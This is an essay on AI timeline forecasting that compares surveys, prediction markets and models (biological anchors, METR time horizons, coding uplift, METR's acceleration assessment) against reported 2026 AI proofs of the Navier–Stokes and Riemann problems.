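Forecasters have mostly asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them before 2026. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), AI researchers estimated when each of 39 tasks would become feasible for one of the best-resourced labs. They estimated that solving a long-standing problem of this kind was 27 years away, in about 2050, which was longer than for any other task. Their estimates were 17 years for wiring a new house and 19 for researching and writing a good machine learning paper.

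AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, repeated it in December 2024, and the date for such a problem was then about 2054, according to Todd. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had meanwhile moved the other way, from 2047 to 2042. So the researchers expected machines to outdo workers at everything 12 years before AI could solve a famous open problem. This isn't quite a contradiction, because human workers had solved only one of the seven. The two dates also come from partly different people, since only about 250 researchers estimated each task in 2023. But the researchers clearly didn't see these problems as an early step towards HLMI.

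Forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution sooner. In January 2025, the median forecast for *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2033, though only 14 people had made one. In November 2025, 230 forecasters put the chance at 38% for *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020).

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers forecasts made by 277 experts in August and September 2025. Their median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. People with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one. People with low forecasts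 replied that a gifted student can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Several thought AI would need an entirely new architecture.

The forecasts for 2027 also reflect a rule unrelated to AI. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the Clay Institute does not accept a solution until at least two years after its publication. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", and anyone who forecast 2% will score extremely well on it, despite what AI did in 2026.

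### From Navier–Stokes to Riemann

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem about them asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 8, 2026) presents a proof by an internal system that this can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth force applied to it. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof at once, and they finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

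People did much of the organising. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups and passed the most useful ideas between them. When the agents unexpectedly solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to this one.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described Claude's failed attempt at the problem, which made progress on a related question. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. In the announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes guiding the work to a promising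 setting, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The Lean version is about 17 million lines long. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised nearly all forecasters, even though they had just seen another Millennium problem solved. Metaculus's date for a proof was in the 2040s in July and still around 2035 just before the announcement, although some of those forecasts were probably out of date. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050 just 35 days before the announcement. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would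 be solved by the end of the year.

A computer has checked both proofs, so sceptics can't attribute these results to generous grading or leaked answers, as people sometimes do with benchmarks. The only dispute is about what reaching the milestone means.

### How much nearer does this bring AGI?

The researchers surveyed in December 2024 were wrong about mathematics by about 28 years. At least part of that error must have been specific to mathematics, because correcting their forecast for HLMI by the same amount gives dates that are already known to be wrong. The simplest correction, subtracting 28 years from their 2042 date for HLMI, gives 2014, a decade before the survey. Scaling the date also fails. AI needed less than two years for something they expected to take 29, so it went about 17 times as fast as they expected. At that pace, HLMI would have arrived in early 2026, but machines still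 can't do every task better than human workers.

The size of that part depends on what a forecaster believed beforehand. Three hypothetical readers, like the one in the earlier example, each give AGI before 2032 a 30% chance. Each also gives AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, which was Todd's own forecast. Out of 1,000 possible futures, each reader expects a solution in 70. They differ only in how many of those 70 futures they think also have AGI before 2032.

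| Reader's view of the link | Solutions in the 300 futures with short timelines | Solutions in the 700 futures with long timelines | Probability of short timelines after a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 56 | 14 | 80% |
| Weak | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| None | 21 | 49 | 30% |

All three made the same forecast and were equally surprised, but the first should now be fairly confident of short timelines, while the third shouldn't change their timelines at all.

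Most people aren't sure how strong the link is, and a surprise should change their minds about that as well. Suppose a fourth reader thinks it equally likely that hard mathematics requires general ability and that a narrow ability is enough. If it requires general ability, the reader gives a solution a 20% chance under short timelines and 2% under long ones. If a narrow ability is enough, the chance is 15% either way. Out of 2,000 futures, 1,000 of each kind, AI solves the problem in these:

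- 60 with short timelines where mathematics requires general ability
- 14 with long timelines where it requires general ability
- 45 with short timelines where a narrow ability is enough
- 105 with long timelines where a narrow ability is enough

Short timelines make up 105 of these 224 futures, so their probability rises from 30% to 47%. The probability that a narrow ability is enough also rises, from 50% to 67%. This reader should conclude both that AGI is probably nearer and that mathematics was a poorer proxy than it seemed. In most of the futures with long timelines, the mathematical ability turned out to be narrow.

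A second solution adds less evidence. If it were as likely as the first in each group of futures, it would raise this reader's estimate only from 47% to 54%. The Riemann proof should probably raise it by less than that, because whatever made AI good enough for Navier–Stokes also made the Riemann proof more likely. thezvi reports feeling only a small lurch at the news, since earlier results in mathematics had already caused most of the update.

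These solutions should most affect forecasts for other open problems in mathematics, where the link is fairly obvious, but even those forecasts can move too far. Within a week of the Riemann announcement, the probability on prediction markets that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. thezvi called this an overreaction, but also thought 5% had been too low.

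### Was mathematics easier than it looked?

There is some evidence that AI succeeds when a problem happens to suit it. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* describes as 372 families of results. The results came from about 4,000 open problems, so the model produced a publishable result for fewer than one in ten. That is a very large number of results, but someone who looks only at the successes will overestimate how well the model does on a typical problem.

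Later that month an OpenAI model completed the first half of another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills theory that physicists use to describe subatomic forces. The model could build on techniques from the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that this half could have been finished by the 1990s if more people had been as skilled as the mathematician behind those techniques. Witten sees no such starting point for the second half and guesses that it is "pretty far off." If AI solves that half soon, it will be harder to argue that AI only completes what people have nearly finished.

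The Riemann hypothesis is a better test because people had singled it out in advance. In December 2024 Yudkowsky told readers to imagine how they would feel if AI had just proved it, and to feel that way already, because the news was bound to come. After the proof, he argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. On this argument, the sceptic may well be right that the ability is limited to problems whose answers a machine can check, but if those include AI research, it could still bring AGI much closer. Understanding AI raises the opposite possibility, that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

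Mathematicians value famous problems partly because solving one usually means inventing ideas that are useful elsewhere. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. They were worried about what AI companies are doing to mathematics, not writing about timelines, but the distinction applies here too. No human yet fully understands the Riemann proof. There will be a much stronger case that AI has the ability the problem was supposed to demand if mathematicians find general new ideas in the proof, but sceptics will have a better argument if it turns out to be an enormous assembly of known techniques.

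Not all sceptics who made forecasts in 2025 can use that argument, though. Some of LEAP's low forecasters wrote that a Millennium problem needed deep conceptual breakthroughs that current kinds of AI couldn't make. Like the first reader in the table, they believed in a strong link. If they now decide that the problems never needed such breakthroughs, they should admit that they misjudged the problems and be less sure of what they think other kinds of work require. Mayland is in a better position, having mentioned in advance that tasks people find extremely hard might be fairly easy for a machine.

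### The same scores and different decades

The dispute between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil over benchmarks concerns the same link more generally. Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median of about 2031 for AGI when he set out the disagreement on social media, while Erdil has argued that AGI is several decades away. Epoch AI points out that people can differ this much even if they forecast the same benchmark scores.

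Suppose two people both expect AI to reach the top of today's benchmarks at the end of 2027. One expects AGI three and a half years later, in mid-2031, and the other expects it 25 years later, at the end of 2052. (The gaps are invented.) If AI tops the benchmarks a year early, each may reasonably move their AGI date a year earlier, which leaves them as far apart as before. To narrow their disagreement, they would need evidence about the gap itself, such as how well a model with top scores does an ordinary job.

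Benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Epoch AI gives the example of RE-Bench. Its tasks give quick, clear feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

Progress in mathematics counts against Erdil's side of the argument in one respect. Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new insights. AI went from high FrontierMath scores to solving famous open problems within months, so this specific version of the view that benchmarks mislead turned out to be wrong. But both kinds of problem are mathematics, with answers a computer can check, and the step from a benchmark to an ordinary job is much longer.

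### Impressive and useful

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models keep getting more impressive at the pace people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the pace people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thought that the AI Digest forecasts for 2025 largely supported this, though revenue may be an exception. Researchers have since tested AI's usefulness more directly.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort. At that rate of progress, the technology doesn't seem decades away from being useful.

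The score exaggerates how suddenly AI improved, because each project either meets the professional standard or doesn't. Work can improve steadily from terrible to nearly good enough while still scoring zero, and the score then climbs quickly as many projects begin to meet the standard. The 2.5% in 2025 would therefore have misled a sceptic who used it to judge how far away 40% was. Clients can hand freelance projects to strangers, so these projects probably require less knowledge of an organisation than most jobs do. Even so, the best model fails to meet the standard on most of them. In the same Anthropic release, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each score only about 21%.

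Epoch AI tested six models on its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published three days before the Riemann announcement. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level in analysing a data centre.

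Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but when staff graded their work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. The benchmarks did not reflect a difference that would matter a great deal to an employer. This is good evidence for Erdil's view of benchmarks, though it comes from one small organisation whose work is mostly research. It is weaker evidence of how long the gap will last. Fable 5.2's average of above 80% suggests that it isn't far short of the standard, and scores on the Remote Labor Index have already risen quickly once models got close.

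Revenue fits Patel's remark worst. The AI Digest forecasters, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, predicted only about half the revenue that leading AI companies were earning by the end of 2025. People pay for what they find useful, so AI's usefulness seems to have grown faster than even people with short timelines predicted. But a company can pay for AI that speeds up its programmers even if the AI can't replace any of them, so its spending doesn't show whether full replacement is two years away or 20. A sceptic can therefore accept the growth and keep a long timeline, but can no longer base that timeline on AI being slow to become useful.

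## Turning a near-term trend into an arrival date

Lifland and Erdil disagree mainly about the step from benchmark scores to AGI, and anyone who builds an explicit model has to specify that step. Modellers usually take a quantity they can measure now, extrapolate its growth, and estimate when it will reach the level that advanced AI requires. Near-term forecasts can supply the starting value and the growth rate. But nobody can measure that level until the AI exists, so the date is no more reliable than the modeller's assumption about it.

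### Biological anchors with a crowd's inputs

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. The AI systems of the time offered little guidance, so she looked for comparisons in biology. These ranged from the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood to the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. These "biological anchors" gave her a very wide probability distribution for the amount needed. She then forecast when a developer could afford that much computation, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets.

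The XPT included questions about some of Cotra's inputs. Hadshar reports the results of replacing those inputs with the superforecasters' answers while keeping Cotra's distribution for the requirement. The table gives the approximate probability that enough computation for transformative AI is attainable.

| By | Cotra's inputs (2020) | XPT superforecasters' inputs (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 3% |
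| 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| 2100 | 78% | 61% |

Expectations about hardware, algorithms and spending therefore account for the whole difference, and by 2050 they cut the probability by more than half. The date when the computation becomes affordable may also differ from the date when the AI arrives. Cotra thought her model would overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, when data or testing might hold developers back, and underestimate it in the long run, when someone might have found another route. She was willing to use it as a rough timeline for 10 to 50 years ahead.

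Hadshar also tried the superforecasters' inputs in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which estimates the training compute needed for transformative AI from scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's training compute and its performance. Epoch's default inputs gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI, and the superforecasters' inputs gave 2065. The biggest cause of the 29-year gap was the difference in growth rates for spending on the largest training runs. The superforecasters' answers implied growth of about 6% to 11% a year, compared with Epoch's 34% to 91%.

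The superforecasters' spending forecasts soon looked too low. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch put the largest reasonable run at $60 million in 2023. At the growth rates the superforecasters predicted, spending would not rise from $35 million to $60 million until between 2030 and 2033. They made their last forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out, and some of their reasoning now looks mistaken. One team noted that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Another wondered whether companies were about to "come to their senses" and stop spending so much.

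The input for algorithms may have been wrong for a different reason. The XPT question asked how efficiently researchers could train a model to classify ImageNet pictures, and the answers had to stand in for progress in algorithms generally. One team pointed out that nobody seemed to be submitting results to the leaderboard OpenAI had created for this purpose, which might mean that few people were trying. That could justify forecasting slow progress on the ImageNet question without giving much reason to expect slow progress in AI.

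Anyone who accepts these models should therefore move the superforecasters' date of 2065 earlier. The superforecasters plainly didn't accept them. With their inputs, the Direct Approach model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median forecast was under 4% in the follow-up survey, which defined transformative AI as explosive economic growth. If they thought this was practically impossible by 2070 unless the model was right, they gave the model only about a 7% chance of being right. Some XPT teams had argued that AGI needs a breakthrough that no amount of computing power can replace, in which case a jump in spending on computation would not bring AGI closer.

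### From three hours to a work year

The newer *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which the AI Futures Project released that December, drops the comparison with biology. It tracks effective compute to forecast milestones from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. The project at first used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need.

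In May 2026 the best measured 80% time horizon was about 3 hours. Reaching a work year, or about 2,000 hours, takes log₂(2,000/3) ≈ 9.4 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 5.5 months, it reaches a work year in 52 months, around September 2030. If it doubles every 4 months, it gets there in 38 months, in mid-2029. Even at the slower rate, the horizon reaches eight hours around the end of 2026, whereas the median expert forecast in LEAP was 2030.

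A work year is only one possible requirement. The table shows how long other choices would take, counting from May 2026.

| Required 80% time horizon | Doublings from 3 hours | At 5.5 months each | At 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 32 months (early 2029) | 23 months (spring 2028) |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | 52 months (September 2030) | 38 months (mid-2029) |
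| Three work years (6,000 hours) | 11.0 | 60 months (spring 2031) | 44 months (early 2030) |
| One hundred work years (200,000 hours) | 16.0 | 88 months (autumn 2033) | 64 months (autumn 2031) |

Tripling the requirement adds only six to nine months because the time horizon grows exponentially. Even a requirement of a century of work gives a date in the early 2030s. This makes disagreement about the requirement look less important than it is, because everyone in the table assumes that some finite time horizon is enough. The table has no row for the view in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, which argued in 2025 that METR's original study provided little evidence about when AI could replace most workers and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

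The shape of the curve affects the arrival date more than the choice of row does. With the one-year requirement and a first doubling of 4 months, AI's horizon reaches a work year in 38 months if the doubling time stays constant. That falls to 25 months (mid-2028) if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and rises to 58 months (early 2031) if each takes 10% more. In the faster case, the doublings shorten so quickly that the horizon passes every finite length within 40 months, and tripling the requirement adds about two months.

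A year of measurements would barely help to choose between these curves. Three doublings take 12 months on the steady curve, about 11 on the faster one and about 13 on the slower one. By then the 80% horizon would be 24 hours, well into the range where METR doesn't trust its current tasks. So the choice has to rest largely on a theory of what drives progress. AI that helps with AI research should shorten the doubling time, while slower growth in computing power should lengthen it.

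The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, in large part because the project now assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. By comparison, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in the one-year row above moves the arrival date only 14 months earlier.

### Measurements and judgement in April and August

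In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after two revisions, one based mostly on data and the other on judgement. AI Futures Project explains that he cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after METR updated its method and newly measured models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, kept up the fast growth seen since 2024. He also cut the required time horizon from three work years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

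In the envelope calculation, the two revisions together shorten the timeline by 23 months. The doubling time accounts for 14 to 16 of those months and the requirement for the other six to nine, depending on which change comes first. (The actual forecast moved by about 18 months, since the full model has many other parts.) Most of the change therefore came from new measurements. Lifland's forecast supports this, because his median also moved by more than a year, from early 2032 to mid-2030, with a doubling time of 4.5 months and no mention in the update of a change to his requirement.

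Kokotajlo's two revisions are less independent than they look, because Opus 4.6 contributed to both. This isn't necessarily double counting, since a model can be more useful than its time horizon suggests, and someone who has used it may reasonably conclude that a shorter horizon is enough. But if Opus 4.6 was overrated, that error would have shifted both numbers in the same direction.

By August the forecasters largely agreed with their critics about time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that people disagree widely about the shape of the curve. Their answer was to add two other quantities, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, and to combine the results. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software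 engineers at AI companies, so an uplift of 1 means no help at all. In the simplest version, the part above 1 grows exponentially:

months until Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and d at 5, which puts the arrival 21 months away, in May 2028.

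This answers the objection about the requirement fairly well, since using the full model's U of 32 instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months. The weak point is now the estimate of present uplift. If uplift in August was 1.2, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2029, and if it was 4, in September 2027. The available evidence covers that whole range. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April reported an average of 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful to the company as having everyone work four times as fast, and adds that anyone who did believe it should radically shorten their timelines. Uncertainty about today's uplift is still preferable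 to uncertainty about the requirement, because researchers can run more studies of uplift.

Estimating the growth rate also required judgement. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos was above the company's long-term trend. They accept that staff probably exaggerate, but argue that the exaggeration would have to grow over time to produce such a steep rise. That is right if staff overstate the gain by the same factor in every survey. Kokotajlo then settled on 5 months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who both thought the doubling time was longer.

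Time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is only modest support for those dates, because the same people chose the settings for all three methods, and all three measures rise when a company releases a better coding model. The dates varied more between forecasters than between methods. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive in late 2070 or later. All these dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they should be earlier than the forecasts of a crowd that allows for regulation or war.

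### Progress at twice the old rate

The main new input in November was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the results quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

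That range makes a large difference to the arrival date. If a milestone is four years away at the old rate, it is 37 months away at 1.3 times that rate, 24 months away at twice the rate, and 16 months away at three times the rate, assuming no further acceleration.

Choices in the analysis widen the range. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative assumptions, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. The lower all-developer figure could mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two other reasons METR gave for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and growth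 between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's own team did not entirely agree about the results.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. This share matters most for extrapolation because an acceleration caused by AI should feed on itself, while one caused by a single large purchase of chips should fade. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raised the second possibility in May, when the case for acceleration depended mainly on Mythos and an unusually large increase in training compute might have explained it. METR now says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that hiring,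 new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. Much of the argument for AI as the cause is that the other explanations fit badly. Anthropic's staff also said AI was helping them enormously, and some informal polls suggested they worked up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those polls as very weak evidence.

### A forecast of 2027

Five days after METR's assessment came out, the AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates by much more than it had in April or August. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously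 given a 50% chance of reaching the milestone before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

They name METR's assessment as the biggest reason. They combined a doubled pace of progress with the 80% of that doubling attributed to AI, and estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (on a multiplicative scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The December 2025 model had given later dates because it assumed that AI would do little to speed up research at this stage, and METR's estimate contradicted that assumption.

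How surprising the news was depends on which of METR's figures a reader uses. Attributing 80% of the 1.4 speed-up for all developers to AI gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.3. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, so by that figure he would have been roughly right and would have little reason to update. Zvi also points out that Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier. Someone who had taken that into account should treat METR's estimate as outside confirmation plus a modest increase, not as news of a doubling.

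To turn the 1.7 into a date, Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model many times and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by that much in November 2026. In those futures the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This is the same operation as discarding imaginary futures in which a milestone fails to happen. But it assumes that the model is sound, and a result to which the model gave less than 4% is a good reason to doubt that. Suppose a reader thought there was an 80% chance that the model and METR's measurement were both sound, and gave a figure of 1.7 or more a 4% chance in that case and a 30% chance otherwise. After seeing the figure, the reader should think it 65% likely that one of them is badly wrong. (The 80% and the 30% are invented.)

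Lifland and colleagues are open about this. They discuss why their model failed, say that they couldn't reach strong conclusions, and don't adopt February 2027 as their forecast. When they also required AI to have been speeding up progress by only 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They then tried several simpler extrapolations that don't depend on the full model:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027.
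- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028.

These estimates agree fairly closely, and their authors think most of them err on the late side because they leave out further acceleration from automation. But they aren't independent evidence. Two of the three start from Anthropic's own figures, and all of them assume that recent improvement will continue until it reaches the required level. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it had little confidence in the conclusion.

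The new data were the pace of the index and Anthropic's figures on automation. The rest was the forecasters' judgement: METR's guess of 80%, the decision to extend the trends, and the weight given to each method. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns that slightly different rates of acceleration lead to very different dates, as the 10% changes in doubling time did above.

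### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to disclose this and list which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also said AI was speeding up research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much."

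Readers are therefore deferring to METR much as they might to a crowd. Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs far more concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR took no payment for the assessment, but critics also worry that it depends on Anthropic's cooperation, since it needs the company's permission to do another. However, Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found it because they were looking for it.

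The data some companies have released on ordinary work suggests later dates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argues that AI handles much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than benchmark extrapolations suggest. From June to October, the length of task that AI could handle at 80% reliability in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. This is a serious objection to the envelope calculation, because a three-hour horizon on tidy tasks may correspond to a much shorter one on messy work, and the gap appears to be widening. The objection is weaker against the November forecast, which depends mostly on Anthropic, because Naam has little data from that company, which hasn't published comparable figures. But METR's estimate of a doubled pace also covers only well-specified tasks, so the same gap could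 exist there.

In half of the simulated futures that Lifland and colleagues kept in the November calculation, a Superhuman AI Researcher exists by February 2027. If there is still none in March, they will have to discard those futures, and their median will move later. This test assumes that a company with such a system would disclose it.

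## Correcting for crowds that have been too slow

LEAP's experts gave 2050 as their median for AGI, and they also guessed far too low on FrontierMath. The argument that 2050 is therefore too late has three premises: crowds have underestimated near-term AI progress, they will keep underestimating it by a similar amount, and their AGI dates contain the same error.

This correction is appealing partly because it uses the crowd's past errors as evidence about the forecasters, so it doesn't depend on how informative a benchmark is about AGI. If a builder always finishes in 60% of the time quoted, a customer can shorten the next quote without knowing anything about building.

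The correction is simple if all three premises hold. Suppose events have been arriving in 60% of the time a crowd allowed for them. A median of 2050 is 24 years from 2026, and 60% of 24 is 14.4, so the corrected median is 2040. The panel's one-in-four date moves from 2039 to about 2034. If events had been arriving in 80% of the forecast time, the median would move only to 2045, and if they had been arriving later than forecast, it would move past 2050.

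The AI Futures Project applied the same method to its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and got a later date. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes writing down a detailed path, waiting, estimating how fast actual progress is following it, and then speeding up or slowing down the rest of the path to match. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Measurable progress in 2025 came at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and in the human workforce pushed it back further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

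A single correction factor like the 65% can depend on many choices, including how to average. The 65% gives each category of prediction equal weight, because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned compute. The median of the individual predictions is 84%, which would put superintelligence in mid-2028 instead of mid-2029, before any allowance for slower growth. The pace of time horizons was 66% when compared with the project's originally published graph, which contained an error, and 104% when compared with a trajectory from its model.

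### Four surprises in the XPT

The XPT offers some of the clearest evidence that forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned in 2022 to what AI later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
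|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are the chances that people gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, an unbiased forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions. With four independent questions, an unbiased forecaster would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about once in 1,000 tries, and 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about once in 25. On this calculation, the superforecasters were almost certainly biased, but the experts could conceivably have been unlucky.

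The questions weren't independent, though. Two of the four are about mathematics, and all four depend on how quickly language models improved after 2022. If one unexpected development drove all four results, the superforecasters missed a single event they had given roughly a 10% chance, as good forecasters fairly often do.

Other contests make bad luck a less convincing explanation. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, asked professional forecasters to predict the best score on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. They expected 12.7%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The result was far higher. Forecasts for 2023 in a follow-up contest were also too low. Metaculus's tournament crowd underestimated benchmark scores too, although it overestimated compute and the number of papers.

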